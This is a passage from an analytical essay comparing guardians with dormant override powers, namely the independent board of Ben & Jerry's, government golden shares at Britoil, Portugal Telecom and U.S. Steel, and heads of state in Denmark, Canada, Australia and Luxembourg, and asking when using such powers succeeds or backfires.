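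But the chief executive had already overruled the board in July 2021, when he changed its announcement. Peltz had joined Unilever's board before the first settlement, and the war in Gaza would have reopened the dispute in October 2023 whatever had happened in court. The directors sued again, so Unilever had little reason to doubt that they would fight, but it had learned that it could bypass them.

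The board's first defeat probably made it look easier to resist, but the trouble that came with the fight also gave the owner a stronger reason to weaken or remove it. In a stock market filing in November 2025, Magnum warned investors that Ben & Jerry's governance structure might pose risks to Magnum's reputation and operations. Within weeks, it changed the rules for directors, which suggests it did not consider the board harmless.

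This may be why the directors fared worse than states that fight and lose, which in Grieco's research faced fewer new challenges from the same opponent. A defeated state that has shown it will fight can do so again, but Magnum could deny these directors another chance.

### Do guardians who can overrule investors backfire?

This history is the basis for much of Fried and Reiter's argument that guardians may do too much. Such guardians answer to nobody, and a company cannot easily reward them for good work because, unlike profit, benefit to society has no agreed measure. Fried and Reiter call harm to both investors and mission "double trouble", and the danger of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

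They do not treat losses to investors as proof of failure, because such guardians exist to give up profit when the mission requires it. They think the arrangement fails when the guardians sacrifice profit and also damage the mission, and they see this pattern at Ben & Jerry's and in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. They expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, and they think a shareholder override like Anthropic's can reduce the risk. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society much good while competitors have none.

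#### The mission

Fried and Reiter are largely right about the board's stated aim. The directors wanted to stop the sales, but Zinger, who had held a licence that would expire, now owns the business and can run it indefinitely. The directors evidently did not regard the transfer as a success, since they sued to undo it, even though it arguably ended the company's own part in the sales. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

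They also argue that the board went beyond its mandate, but this reading is too narrow. The listed priorities did concern matters such as sustainability, charity and growth hormones in milk, and the company's articles called its mission "nonpartisan". Ben & Jerry's had also agreed in 2000 to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. However, the same mission statement speaks of eliminating injustice in "international communities" and supporting nonviolent ways to achieve peace, and the agreement let the mission evolve. The board's power over trademark licences was also separate from the list of priorities.

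The practical objection is more serious. If Israeli law did prevent the company from leaving the settlements while staying in the rest of Israel, the directors needed to find a lawful way to separate the two or be ready to defend leaving the country altogether. The public announcement included a promise to stay, which the directors disowned in their own statement, and neither document explained how the plan would work. Their defeat was therefore partly a failure of judgement, even if one shares their view of the settlements.

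#### The losses

Fried and Reiter note that Unilever's share price fell sharply around the time of the announcement, wiping out almost $10 billion in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. They acknowledge that Unilever also released disappointing financial results at about that time. Their source is a Business Insider article from 22 July 2021, three days after the announcement, whose headline attributes the fall to rising commodity prices and their effect on profit margins. Isolating the board's effect would require comparing Unilever's shares with those of similar companies between the announcement and the results. Fried and Reiter do not do this, so the $10 billion is not an estimate of what the decision cost.

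The pension fund sales were also small relative to Unilever. New York's $111 million stake was less than 0.1 per cent of the company's market value, and someone else bought the shares. Fried and Reiter include Jope's retirement among the consequences, but it followed a failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business as well as Peltz's arrival. Even the separation of the ice cream brands had a commercial reason. Van den Hoek reports that Unilever's profit margin on ice cream was less than half its margin in other categories, such as personal care.

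Still, the decision clearly did some harm. It led to several lawsuits and investigations and took up senior managers' time. Unilever said that in March 2025, almost three years after the transfer, at least nine states still had it or Ben & Jerry's on their boycott lists. According to press reports, the company's position on the conflict was also one obstacle to selling the ice cream business to private equity firms. The damage has not been measured, but it was probably well below $10 billion.

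#### Three companies

Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind. Investors cannot remove the guardians at two of them, and both of those companies had a public crisis. Two out of two is not decisive, because even if only a quarter of such arrangements ever broke down, two companies picked at random would both do so one time in sixteen. The two cases also differ. OpenAI's directors controlled the whole company and dismissed its leader, while the Ben & Jerry's board had a few narrow rights and used one of them against a single licence.

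The definition also affects the result. Fried and Reiter leave out Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors to overrule, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where the mission and the investors' interests mostly agree. This makes sense for studying sharp conflicts, but it leaves only the companies where a clash was most likely. They acknowledge that guardians will not always backfire, and their two cases show that it can happen but provide little evidence of how often.

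Ben & Jerry's also went 21 years without an open conflict, and Fried and Reiter accept that its guardians worked well enough for most of that time. Whether this counts as success depends on what Unilever would have done without them. Unilever might have allowed many of the campaigns anyway for commercial reasons, since one of its executives said in 2000 that much of the brand's success came from its connection to "basic human values". The dispute over the Waterbury plant is better evidence, because Unilever wanted something else and gave way. If the board's account is accurate, it had real influence over at least one decision that affected several hundred people's livelihoods or, more broadly, a small town's economy.

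### Weak rights against the parent

Other legal scholars put less of the blame on the directors and more on the agreement. Van den Hoek argues that its promises about the social mission were too vague to enforce, and that those in the 2022 settlement were too. For example, Unilever promised to "respect and acknowledge" the board's responsibility without saying who would prevail when that responsibility conflicted with its own control of operations. Van den Hoek found that the independent directors' control of their own seats had protected the mission much better than these promises, and advises founders to keep such control in place if they sell.

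That was a fair conclusion in the spring of 2025, when the independent directors still held their seats. By early 2026, Magnum had removed them by changing the eligibility rules. A right to choose one's successors therefore offers little protection if the owner can change the qualifications. The court has not yet decided whether Magnum was entitled to do so.

Castel's ruling exposed another weakness. The agreement promised Ben & Jerry's an injunction, but Unilever owned the company and appointed its chief executive. The independent directors were the ones with a reason to enforce the promise, and in Castel's reading they could not sue in the company's name. A better agreement would have explicitly given them that right, along with legal funding that the owner could not cut off. It would also have barred the owner from transferring the brand in any country without their consent, as Unilever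 did in 2022.

A more ambitious legal proposal would change the parent's duties. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business did, and the merger agreement would only have to guarantee that its board was independent. The law would require the parent to help the subsidiary pursue its purpose, and the parent's shareholders could sue if it obstructed the subsidiary. The companies would not have to foresee every dispute in a contract, but the proposal relies on shareholders to defend a mission that may be costing them money. In 2022 KLP, a Norwegian pension fund, criticised Unilever for abandoning the board's position, while other shareholders sued the company for failing to warn them about the risks of the boycott.

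Unilever could make Zinger's business permanent, the outcome Fried and Reiter find most damning, only because the board could not stop the transfer. Had the court blocked it, his licence might have expired at the end of 2022 and the directors might have got what they wanted, at least for a time. Unilever would then have faced more lawsuits and divestment. Better enforcement of guardians' rights would thus make them less likely to defeat their own mission but more likely to hurt investors, while a shareholder override would do the reverse. The choice between them depends on how far to trust the guardians' judgement, and the directors' handling of the Israeli licence is a reason for caution.

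## Government golden shares: Britoil, Portugal Telecom and U.S. Steel

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had little to rely on except a contract, and no court enforced it in time to help them. A government that holds a golden share can also rely on its power to tax the company, grant its permits and change the laws it works under. Britain tested such a share against BP in 1987, Portugal against the Spanish operator Telefónica in 2010, and the United States against U.S. Steel in 2025, but only the American government got the decision it wanted.

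### Britoil

Britain privatised Britoil, a North Sea oil producer, in two stages in 1982 and 1985, but kept one special share. If a bidder bought most of the ordinary shares, the special share would give the government a controlling vote, including the power to replace the whole board. In 1982 Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, told Parliament that the share would be "the most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government considered unacceptable.

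Ministers stayed vague about the share for as long as they could. A Treasury minister replied in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, that if a bid came, the government would consider all the circumstances. BP then bid £2.27 billion. In December 1987, hours after the takeover regulator let the bid go ahead, the Treasury announced that it would use the share "to prevent any bidder from gaining control of the Britoil board", as NZPA-Reuter's *B.P. bid rejected* reported. Prime Minister Thatcher (1988) was more guarded in a January letter to the leader of the opposition, writing that the government intended to use the share "in present circumstances".

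BP kept buying. According to the Los Angeles Times' *British Remove Major Obstacle to Britoil Sale*, BP had 79.8 per cent of the ordinary shares by 23 February 1988 and was paying 500 pence for each, or about £2.5 billion for the whole company. It would hardly have paid so much if it had expected the government to keep control of the board.

That day Lawson, by now chancellor, told the Commons that the government would not use the share as long as BP kept certain promises (Hansard, 1988). The main ones were as follows. BP would raise exploration spending to between £300 million and £325 million a year by 1990, against about £200 million for the two companies in 1988. It would try to increase the recoverable reserves of Britoil's fields by at least 5 per cent, run its British North Sea business from Glasgow, and keep total jobs in Glasgow and Aberdeen from falling because of the takeover.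 The government would also have a say in choosing Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors.

The exercise of the golden share failed because the government withdrew its threat, and BP got Britoil. Lawson denied this, saying that his 1982 promise had covered only unacceptable buyers and that BP was acceptable on these terms. But the Treasury's December announcement had referred to "any bidder". John Smith, the opposition's finance spokesman, said BP had correctly judged that ministers would not stand by their assurances, and even a Conservative MP called the bid a direct challenge to the government.

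The government retreated because it was unwilling to run an oil company against the wishes of an owner it otherwise approved of. Staff opposition to government control does not explain the retreat. Britoil's board was resisting BP, and Smith had told the Commons in January that managers and employees were worried about the takeover, according to Hansard (1988). If the government had replaced BP's directors, it could have expected a good deal of help from inside the company.

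The government kept the share for two more years to enforce the promises. In July 1990 the energy minister, Peter Morrison, said in a statement in Hansard (1990) that BP had kept all of them. Reserves in Britoil's producing fields had risen by 24.5 per cent, and BP had added about 500 jobs. The Commons energy committee doubted that BP had kept to the spirit of its promise on Scottish jobs and wanted the government to hold on to the share for the time being, but Morrison redeemed it.

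It is hard to know how much difference the promises made, since BP might have done much of this without them. The opposition pointed out that the exploration target was below what the two companies had spent in 1985, before oil prices collapsed. BP itself was to operate only 39 of the 87 wells counted towards its 1990 drilling plans. Ministers had declined to replace the board over the loss of the whole company, so a threat to replace it over a missed jobs target was not very believable. But BP had other reasons to comply, such as having made the promises publicly and having long-term business with the same government.

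### Portugal Telecom

Portugal Telecom and Telefónica jointly controlled Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator. Telefónica, which wanted full ownership, offered €5.7 billion for Portugal Telecom's half in May 2010, then €6.5 billion, and finally €7.15 billion just before a shareholders' meeting on 30 June. Shareholders backed the sale with 73.9 per cent of the votes cast, according to *EU rules against Portugal's use of golden share in Brazil deal*. The Portuguese state then blocked it with 500 special shares, which carried a veto over changes to the company's articles and other important decisions, according to Telecompaper's *EU court rules govt's golden shares in PT illegal*.

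Eight days later the European Court of Justice ruled that the special shares broke EU law. The European Commission had sent the case to the Court in 2008, so the veto did not cause the ruling. Telefónica could therefore make its offers knowing that the Court might strike down the state's power, which helps explain why the shares did not deter it.

The sale remained unsettled after this legal defeat. The Court had not said whether its ruling applied to past uses of the shares, according to Connectivity Business News' *ECJ* (2010). MLex's *Portuguese Government* (2010) reported that a Portuguese minister disagreed with the Court and insisted that the special rights would stay. According to City AM's *PT's golden shares ruled illegal by EU*, the government was looking for a way to comply while protecting national interests, and some analysts took this to mean that it would seek concessions from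 Telefónica.

On 28 July Telefónica agreed to pay €7.5 billion, some of it in later instalments. This was €350 million, or 5 per cent, more than the offer the government had blocked. Bargaining before the veto had already raised the price by €1.45 billion, or 25 per cent. Telefónica was in a hurry to combine Vivo with its fixed-line business in Brazil, and a long argument over the status of the veto would have held that up. It probably agreed to the extra €350 million at least partly to avoid this delay.

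The other change in terms mattered more to the government, which wanted Portugal Telecom to keep a large business in Brazil. On the day of the sale, the company agreed to buy about 22 per cent of another Brazilian operator, Oi, and the government dropped its objection. The government therefore gained something from its veto, even though the veto failed in law and did not stop the sale. But Oi filed for bankruptcy protection in 2016, and Portugal Telecom's shareholders would have been much better off if the company had kept the cash.

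### What EU law allows

The European Court of Justice (2010) objected to Portugal's special shares in Portugal Telecom because the state's influence over the company might discourage investors from other member states. Golden share cases usually start with this objection. A government can justify the restriction if it protects an important public interest and goes no further than necessary. Portugal argued that it needed its rights to keep the telephone network available in a crisis, a war or a terrorist attack. The Court accepted that this could justify a restriction, but Portugal had not shown why it needed the special shares for this purpose. The rules also did not specify when the state could use them.

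Belgium had passed the same test in 2002. Its energy minister could oppose certain decisions about gas pipelines and other strategic assets, but only after the company had taken them and within a strict time limit. The minister also had to give reasons a court could review. Britain lost a year later over its share in the airport operator BAA, despite arguing that the share was an ordinary matter of company law.

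An open-ended veto may deter many plans because managers cannot tell which ones a minister would block, and in these rulings the Court objects to that uncertainty. A veto that satisfies the Court covers less, but managers have more reason to expect it to survive a legal challenge. Portugal's shares had a very wide scope and a poor chance of surviving in court.

### U.S. Steel

The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed in 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) describes the security agreement's main terms. Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of investment by 2028, and the government received a golden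 share that pays no dividends but lets it appoint one director and veto specified decisions.

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the long list of actions that require written consent under U.S. Steel's charter. They include cutting base salaries before June 2030, letting average spot prices fall below 85 per cent of a benchmark, and closing, idling or selling most of the company's plants before June 2035. The restriction on plants ends in June 2027 for the Granite City Works in Illinois. Any action taken without the required consent is void. The charter names Donald J. Trump and requires consent from him or his designee while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. When Spotlight PA (2025) asked about this, the White House replied that the share belonged to whoever was president.

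The first test came within three months. U.S. Steel's Granite City plant had about 800 workers but had made no steel since 2023, when the company idled the plant's last working blast furnace. It now processed slabs from elsewhere. In early September 2025 the company said it would stop processing slabs there too, but promised to maintain the plant and not to lay anyone off or cut pay. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick said he would not allow it and that Trump would use the share, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Paoli (2025) in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*.

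On 19 September the company reversed its plan. Transport Topics' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025) reports that three days later the White House said publicly that it had blocked the plan by threatening to use the share. U.S. Steel declined to discuss this. The union and a local member of Congress had also opposed the plan, but the company changed course within days of Lutnick's call, so his threat is the most likely explanation.

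The U.S. Steel case was not a hard test of the golden share. The company planned to keep paying 800 people at a plant that would process nothing, so it had less to gain from the plan than from closing the plant outright. BP and Telefónica, by contrast, were pursuing purchases worth billions. The government also never had to prove its reading of the charter. The charter allows some temporary idling, and U.S. Steel maintained throughout that it was complying with the agreement.

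A ban on idling a plant is also weaker than most powers that withhold consent, because it works only if managers keep operating the plant. They could have complied while sending Granite City very few slabs. Instead, U.S. Steel began restarting one of the plant's two blast furnaces in December 2025, and by the end of March 2026 the plant was making steel again, with about 400 new employees. U.S. Steel (2026) attributes the restart to customer demand. The veto did not require the restart, though the government may have made it easier by keeping the plant open.

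The government has since made its use of the share more routine. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) delegated his powers of consent to an under secretary of commerce and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the company's board. An official who follows the company weekly is more likely than a president to notice a doubtful plan early, and can object before managers announce it.

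The golden share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union American plants, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law article. The union had feared this since the Nippon Steel bid and had to seek protection through bargaining. In November 2026 it reached a labour agreement that commits the company to invest $4.5 billion in plants where the union represents workers, according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026). The share's protection for Granite City is also temporary, since managers will no longer need the government's consent to close it from June 2027.

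### What happened to other golden shares

After BP's success, bidders seem to have challenged some British golden shares and respected others. In 1989 Ford began buying shares in the carmaker Jaguar, whose golden share capped any one holding at 15 per cent until the end of 1990. The government waived the cap fourteen months early, and Ford bought the company. But the regional electricity companies, which Britain privatised two years after the Britoil affair, stayed independent until around the time their special shares expired in 1995. A rush of takeovers followed, which suggests that the shares had still been keeping buyers out.

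Bidders therefore appear to have judged each share by its purpose and how much ministers cared about it, much as Press would expect. Before BP's bid, in papers from late 1987 published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, ministers had already distinguished permanent shares that protected defence or other strategic industries from temporary ones that sheltered newly privatised companies. They expected to redeem the share in Amersham, a medical and scientific products company, "sooner rather than later". Britain's later redemptions are thus poor evidence that the Britoil defeat discredited golden shares, especially as the government still holds one in the defence company BAE Systems.

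Portugal gave up its special rights in Portugal Telecom in July 2011. The immediate cause was its bailout by the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, which required the government to abolish them, though the ruling had already made them hard to defend. The Court also ruled against Portuguese special rights in the electricity company EDP in 2010 and the oil company Galp in 2011. Both cases had started before the Vivo veto, so the veto did not cause them.

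Other European governments redesigned their powers. After losing in court, Italy replaced its golden shares in 2012 with a "golden power", a law that lets ministers block or set conditions on deals in strategic industries, even if the state has never owned the company. In 2025 it imposed conditions on a bid by the bank UniCredit for a rival, Banco BPM. An Italian court struck down some of them, but UniCredit withdrew its bid in July, blaming the uncertainty. Italy could still deter a large bidder after the legal defeat of its old shares because its new power rested on different rules.

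There is much less evidence from the United States, where the golden share in U.S. Steel has no precedent. The administration has also bought large ordinary stakes in the chipmaker Intel and the rare earth miner MP Materials, but it agreed to both before the Granite City dispute, so its success in that dispute cannot have inspired them.

### Why a weak share can be credible

A government with other powers over a company can deter its managers even if they doubt that its golden share would hold. After the trustee's defeat, the toy maker's managers put the chance that she would veto a plan and prevail at 0.4. If they stood to lose $1 million in that case and gain $1 million otherwise, the plan was worth $200,000 to them on average. But if she could also hold up a permit for another product, at an expected cost to them of $300,000 whether or not her veto held, they would drop the plan even though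 her veto was no stronger than before.

U.S. Steel has good reason not to fight Washington over one plant, because it depends on the government in other ways and expects to be making requests of it for years. In September 2025 a 50 per cent tariff was protecting the company from imported steel. It needs government permits for new investments, and some of its investment duties under the charter depend on getting those permits quickly. It also has to ask the holder of the golden share before it buys a competitor or makes major changes to its sources of raw materials.

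A government's other powers over a company make its threats more credible only if others believe it is willing to use them. Britain had many such powers, since BP needed licences from the same ministers who were threatening it, but the ministers did not want to use them. When Morrison redeemed the share in 1990, he said he did not think it right to intervene in any company. Portugal had fewer powers to use, because the company it most needed to influence was Spanish and EU law protected the purchase.

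This makes it difficult to judge the golden share in U.S. Steel by its success at Granite City. Lutnick might have achieved the same result by telephoning the company about tariffs. The share probably helped by giving him a recognised right to object to this decision, which let the company give way without appearing to submit to an arbitrary demand. But a corporate trustee with an identically worded share would not have the government's other powers.

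### Objections

U.S. Steel could challenge the golden share in court on several grounds, but *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review comment, argues that the company would probably lose. The Defense Production Act lets the government impose conditions on foreign purchases that threaten national security, and courts cannot review the president's finding of such a threat. The companies could still argue that the government had violated their constitutional rights, but the comment finds little sign of that.

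It also defends the share as policy, arguing that the companies consented to it and that a veto leaves more room for discussion than a fixed prohibition. The second argument is good, because managers can explain why a plant should close and an official can agree. Consent is a weaker argument here, because the government would otherwise have kept prohibiting a purchase that both companies badly wanted.

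Some critics question the veto's purpose. Techdirt quotes the trade analyst Scott Lincicome, who wrote that the American armed forces need very little domestic steel and buy none of it from U.S. Steel. If so, it is hard to see how keeping 800 jobs in Illinois protects national security, though it does help a president who wants votes there. The charter names Trump, which strengthens the suspicion that the veto serves political ends. Alvin Velazquez, a professor of labour law, told Bloomberg Law, in an article reprinted by Portside, that the share would give the union significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president but is otherwise "a wild card".

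The share may also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Labour experts in the same article expected U.S. Steel to be more cautious about raising wages because it could no longer adjust its investments freely if the market weakened. Foreign investors may avoid American companies if they think a purchase will bring a government veto over prices and plants. EU law on golden shares is meant to prevent this loss of foreign investment.

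The government's control over tariffs and permits makes its veto credible even when the veto is a mistake. OpenAI's employees could force their board to explain itself or back down, which was useful if the board had misjudged the situation. A steel company that depends on tariffs and permits cannot resist in the same way, even if it has good evidence that a plant should close. U.S. Steel stayed silent after Granite City, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government persuaded its managers or frightened them.

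## Heads of state who used a dormant power: Denmark, Canada, Australia and Luxembourg

The golden share in U.S. Steel dates only from 2025, so it is too early to know how its first use will affect later ones. The record for heads of state is much longer. Many constitutions give a monarch or governor-general large powers on paper, but a convention (an unwritten rule that politicians treat as binding, though courts rarely enforce it) requires that person to follow ministers' advice. Four heads of state relied on the written text when their prime ministers expected them to follow the convention.

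### Denmark, 1920

The Danish constitution of 1849 let the king appoint and dismiss ministers. In 1901 the king accepted that parliament would decide who governed, but nobody changed the constitution's text. Christian X, who took the throne in 1912, had trouble accepting the new practice and clashed repeatedly with political leaders, according to the royal household's own account, *The Story of King Christian X* (Kongehuset, 2012).

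The worst clash was over the border with Germany. After the First World War, the people of Schleswig voted on which country to belong to, and 80 per cent of those in Central Schleswig chose Germany. The king wanted the area anyway. On 29 March 1920 he dismissed the government of Carl Theodor Zahle, which would not claim it, and a day later he made his own lawyer, Otto Liebe, prime minister. (Accounts differ on whether Zahle resigned first.)

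Zahle's Radicals and their Social Democratic allies held a majority, and the trade unions backed them. *The Easter Crisis*, by Copenhagen's labour museum, Arbejdermuseet, recounts that before midnight on the first day, a deputation told the king that union leaders would propose a general strike unless he reinstated Zahle. The king refused. Over the next few days, the unions prepared to strike from 6 April, and a crowd outside the palace shouted "Republic" and "Down with Christian". At three in the morning on 5 April, the king gave in and dismissed Liebe. Arbejdermuseet reports that he had first told Liebe, falsely, that all the party leaders wanted him to go.

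The strike threat was weaker than it looked, because on the night of 30 March union leaders had negotiated a deal with employers that seemed to meet most of their demands. Thorvald Stauning, the Social Democratic leader, knew the deal would make a strike hard to start, but was careful not to show it. The king therefore backed down without learning whether the workers would have walked out. OpenAI's directors similarly backed down in 2023 without learning whether employees would have carried out their threat to leave.

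A caretaker government called an election for 26 April. Zahle's party fell from 32 seats to 17, and he did not return as prime minister. The Liberals and Conservatives, who had regretted Liebe's departure, won 76 of the 140 seats. The king was rid of a government he disliked, but Central Schleswig stayed German, and no Danish monarch has since dismissed a government against its will.

Article 14 of Denmark's present constitution, from 1953, still provides that the king appoints and dismisses ministers. Article 15 requires a prime minister who loses a confidence vote to resign or call an election. Christensen (2020) writes in *The Constitution* that a monarch who will not sign what ministers recommend has to abdicate.

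Christian's popularity recovered quickly. A few months after the crisis, he rode a white horse across the old border into the part of Schleswig that had voted to join Denmark, and the public began to see him as a national symbol. His successors inherited the monarchy's popularity, but nobody expected them to choose governments.

### Canada, 1926

Canada's 1867 constitution lets the governor general dissolve the House of Commons before its term ends and does not mention a prime minister. By convention, the governor general dissolves it when the prime minister asks.

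After Canada's 1925 election, the Liberal prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King stayed in office with the support of a smaller party, although Arthur Meighen's Conservatives had more seats. In June 1926 King asked for an election before the Commons could censure his government over a customs scandal. The governor general, Lord Byng, refused because he thought Meighen should first have a chance to govern. King resigned, and Meighen took over on 29 June.

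Meighen's government collapsed almost at once. Under the rules of the time, anyone who became a minister had to resign from the Commons and win the seat again. Meighen's party had no majority and could not spare the votes, so he appointed only acting ministers. King attacked this arrangement, the government lost a Commons vote by one, and Byng gave Meighen the election he had denied King a few days earlier.

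King campaigned against Byng's decision and won 116 seats to Meighen's 91. Byng's use of the power had failed, because King got the election he wanted and returned to office. But the voters' verdict on Byng was less clear than the seat count, since the Conservatives won 45 per cent of the vote and the Liberals 43 per cent. Later that year a conference of Britain and its dominions agreed that governors general would no longer represent the British government, but would keep the right to refuse an election.

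Since then, no governor general has refused a Canadian prime minister's advice, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Governor General of Canada* (2017). Scholars mostly think the power still exists. The Institute for the Study of the Crown in Canada's *The Crown and the Constitution* argues that the power to refuse assent to laws has lapsed because courts now judge whether a law is valid, but that governors might still refuse to dissolve or suspend a parliament in rare circumstances.

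In 2017, Christy Clark, the premier of British Columbia, lost a confidence vote seven weeks after an election and asked the province's lieutenant governor, Judith Guichon, for another election. *Some Discretion* (2017), from *Parliamentum*, a blog on the Canadian constitution, had just argued that Guichon should grant one only if the opposition also proved unable to govern. Guichon refused Clark's request and appointed the opposition leader, John Horgan. *Parliamentum* pointed out that the absence of one member could bring down his government, but he governed for more than three years.

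Guichon used much the same power as Byng, ninety-one years after his attempt failed. The main difference was that Horgan had a majority through a written agreement with a third party, while Meighen had only hoped for a majority. Her decision to act despite the 1926 precedent is good evidence that a power can survive a defeat if a later guardian picks a better moment.

National governments have been less restrained by the power to refuse. In 2008 Stephen Harper, facing defeat in the Commons, asked Governor General Michaëlle Jean to suspend Parliament. Most constitutional commentators thought she could refuse, but she agreed after deliberating. In 2021 the opposition politician Jagmeet Singh asked a later governor general, Mary Simon, to refuse Justin Trudeau an early election. Ahmed's *Singh writes Governor General to refuse early election* reports the law professor Errol Mendes's reply that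 she could do so in theory, but that nobody had used the power since Britain recognised Canada's independence. Trudeau got his election. The risk of refusal does not seem to have deterred either prime minister from asking.

### Australia, 1975

Under section 64 of the Australian constitution, ministers hold office during the governor-general's pleasure. The section sets no conditions, so Swinburne University (2020) describes the power to dismiss a prime minister as clear, but when and how it can be used as unclear.

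In October 1975 the Australian opposition tried to force an election by using its numbers in the Senate to hold up supply, the money parliament votes to run the government. The Labor prime minister, Gough Whitlam, refused to call one and insisted that the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, could act only on the prime minister's advice. Some lawyers agreed with Whitlam. *A calculated plot, an ambush, a coup*, in Pearls and Irritations, recalls that the solicitor-general, Sir Maurice Byers, saw "grave doubt" that the reserve powers still existed. But a week before Kerr dismissed Whitlam, the Queen's private secretary wrote to Kerr that he believed they did.

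Whitlam did not believe that Kerr would use the power, so it did little to deter him. Kerr hid his intentions, and on 11 November he dismissed Whitlam and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, on condition that Fraser obtain supply and call an election.

Kerr's dismissal of the Labor government could easily have gone wrong. According to Twomey, in *Parliament, the Executive and ViceRegal Reserve Powers*, dissolving parliament without supply would have caused the financial crisis that Kerr wanted to avoid. One young Senate official had predicted for that reason that Kerr would not dismiss the government. But the Senate passed supply that afternoon, before Labor's senators learned that their government had been dismissed. The House of Representatives then voted against Fraser, but too late to stop Kerr from dissolving parliament.

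Labor's supporters were as angry as the Danish Social Democrats had been. But Bob Hawke, who led the national union council, urged them not to hold a general strike, and an election was only a month away. Fraser won it with 91 of the 127 seats. Kerr's decision stood, but protesters followed him for the rest of his term, and he left office early, in 1977.

Fifty years after the dismissal of Australia's government, *The dismissal* (Madden and Laing, 2025) still lists the governor-general's reserve powers among the contested parts of the story. In *Speech* (Leeser, 2025), the conservative politician Julian Leeser called the dismissal the "constitutional resolution" of Australia's most acute political crisis. The journalists Paul Kelly and Troy Bramston have described the powers as "an arcane relic of the medieval Crown", a description The Spectator Australia quotes and rejects. Another article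 in The Spectator Australia argues that a dismissal could happen again because the right is in the constitution, nobody has tried to remove it and the precedent is recent.

Constitutional lawyers tend to treat the power as real but uncertain in scope. Twomey, in *The Unrecognised Reserve Powers*, observes that Australians have worked out its limits largely from past uses, chiefly the dismissals of Whitlam and, in 1932, of Jack Lang, the premier of New South Wales. On this approach, using a power helps to preserve it. Lawyers also still plan for its use. *The Reserve Powers in Times of Political Crisis* (2025) examines what the governor-general should have done in 2018 if Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull had asked for an election during a challenge to his leadership.

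Region (2025) reports that the present governor-general, Sam Mostyn, considers another dismissal "highly unlikely" but told an audience that she would not say it could never happen. Kerr's success may have contributed to both parts of that answer. A prime minister now has good reason to think that a dismissal would hold, but also that a governor-general who remembers what happened to Kerr would be very reluctant to attempt one. In an invented example, if the chance that a dismissal would hold rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while the chance of an attempt fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the overall chance of a successful dismissal would fall from 0.20 to 0.09. The power would then deter less than before, even though its first use had succeeded.

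### Luxembourg, 2008

Article 34 of Luxembourg's constitution required the grand duke to "sanction" and promulgate each law within three months of parliament's vote. Sanctioning a law meant consenting to it, and a law lapsed without that consent. Promulgation only certified the law and ordered people to carry it out.

Lawyers disagreed about what was left of this veto. According to the Luxembourg law professor Luc Heuschling, in Hazell, Krunke and colleagues' *Constitutional Functions of the Monarchy*, most leading scholars held that the grand duke still had an absolute veto in law but could not conceivably use it. One scholar had argued as early as 1949 that custom had abolished it. Grand Duchess Marie-Adélaïde had considered vetoing a schools law in 1912 and later dissolved parliament against its majority's wishes. She had to abdicate in 1919, mainly because people thought she had supported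 the German occupiers. The next two monarchs kept out of politics.

In 2008 Luxembourg's parliament approved a bill to legalise euthanasia by 30 votes to 26. Grand Duke Henri, a Catholic, told the prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, that his conscience would not let him sign. Juncker's government proposed that Henri sign the bill and publish his moral objections, but he declined.

Juncker announced the refusal at a press conference on 2 December and said that all the parties had agreed to amend article 34 so that the grand duke would no longer need to approve laws. According to the magazine forum (2015), he also admitted that he had known of Henri's scruples for months. The private warning had not made parliament drop the bill, but it had given the government time to prepare a way to enact it without his approval.

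Luxembourg's advisory Council of State (Conseil d'Etat) took less than a week to support the change. In *Projet de révision de l’article 34 de la Constitution* (2008), it reasoned that the grand duke's part in making laws had already become purely formal, and that the amendment would bring the written constitution closer to practice. It also noted that the old rule still required Henri to sanction the amendment. He did so, and it became law on 12 March 2009. The *Loi du 16 mars 2009 sur l’euthanasie et l’assistance au suicide* (2009) followed four days later and, like other laws, opens with his name.

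This was a complete failure by removal, since Henri lost the veto over every future law as well. He kept his throne, although in a poll just after the announcement 36 per cent favoured a republic and 31 per cent wanted him to abdicate. Parliament considered stripping the monarch of almost all other powers but later backed away from the idea. Henri reigned until October 2025, when he handed over to his son.

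Belgium had met the same problem in 1990 without changing its constitution. Ministers signed the abortion law in King Baudouin's place under article 93, which covers a king who is unable to reign. The article was meant for cases like the madness of George III, and Belgium had used it only once before, in 1944, for a king whom the Germans held prisoner. Baudouin made clear that he did not want to obstruct parliament. Henri said the same in his Christmas speech, in almost the same words, but by then most people believed that he had tried to block Luxembourg's law.

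Heuschling concludes that refusing assent is less dangerous for monarchs than scholars usually assume. Besides the Belgian and Luxembourg cases, he cites Queen Juliana of the Netherlands, who resisted a bill on membership of the royal house in 1972 until the government dropped it. None of the three monarchs had to abdicate. The cases are weaker evidence that a veto works, because only Juliana stopped the measure she objected to, and it concerned her own family.

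### Why the text outlives the expectation

A power that almost nobody wants used can stay in a constitution just because it is hard to remove. Luxembourg had eased its amendment procedure in 2003, and its politicians needed only about three months to remove the veto. Constitutions elsewhere were harder to amend.

| Country | What it takes to change the text | What happened to the power on paper |
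|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Two votes in parliament with a special majority; a referendum can replace the second | Gone within about three months |
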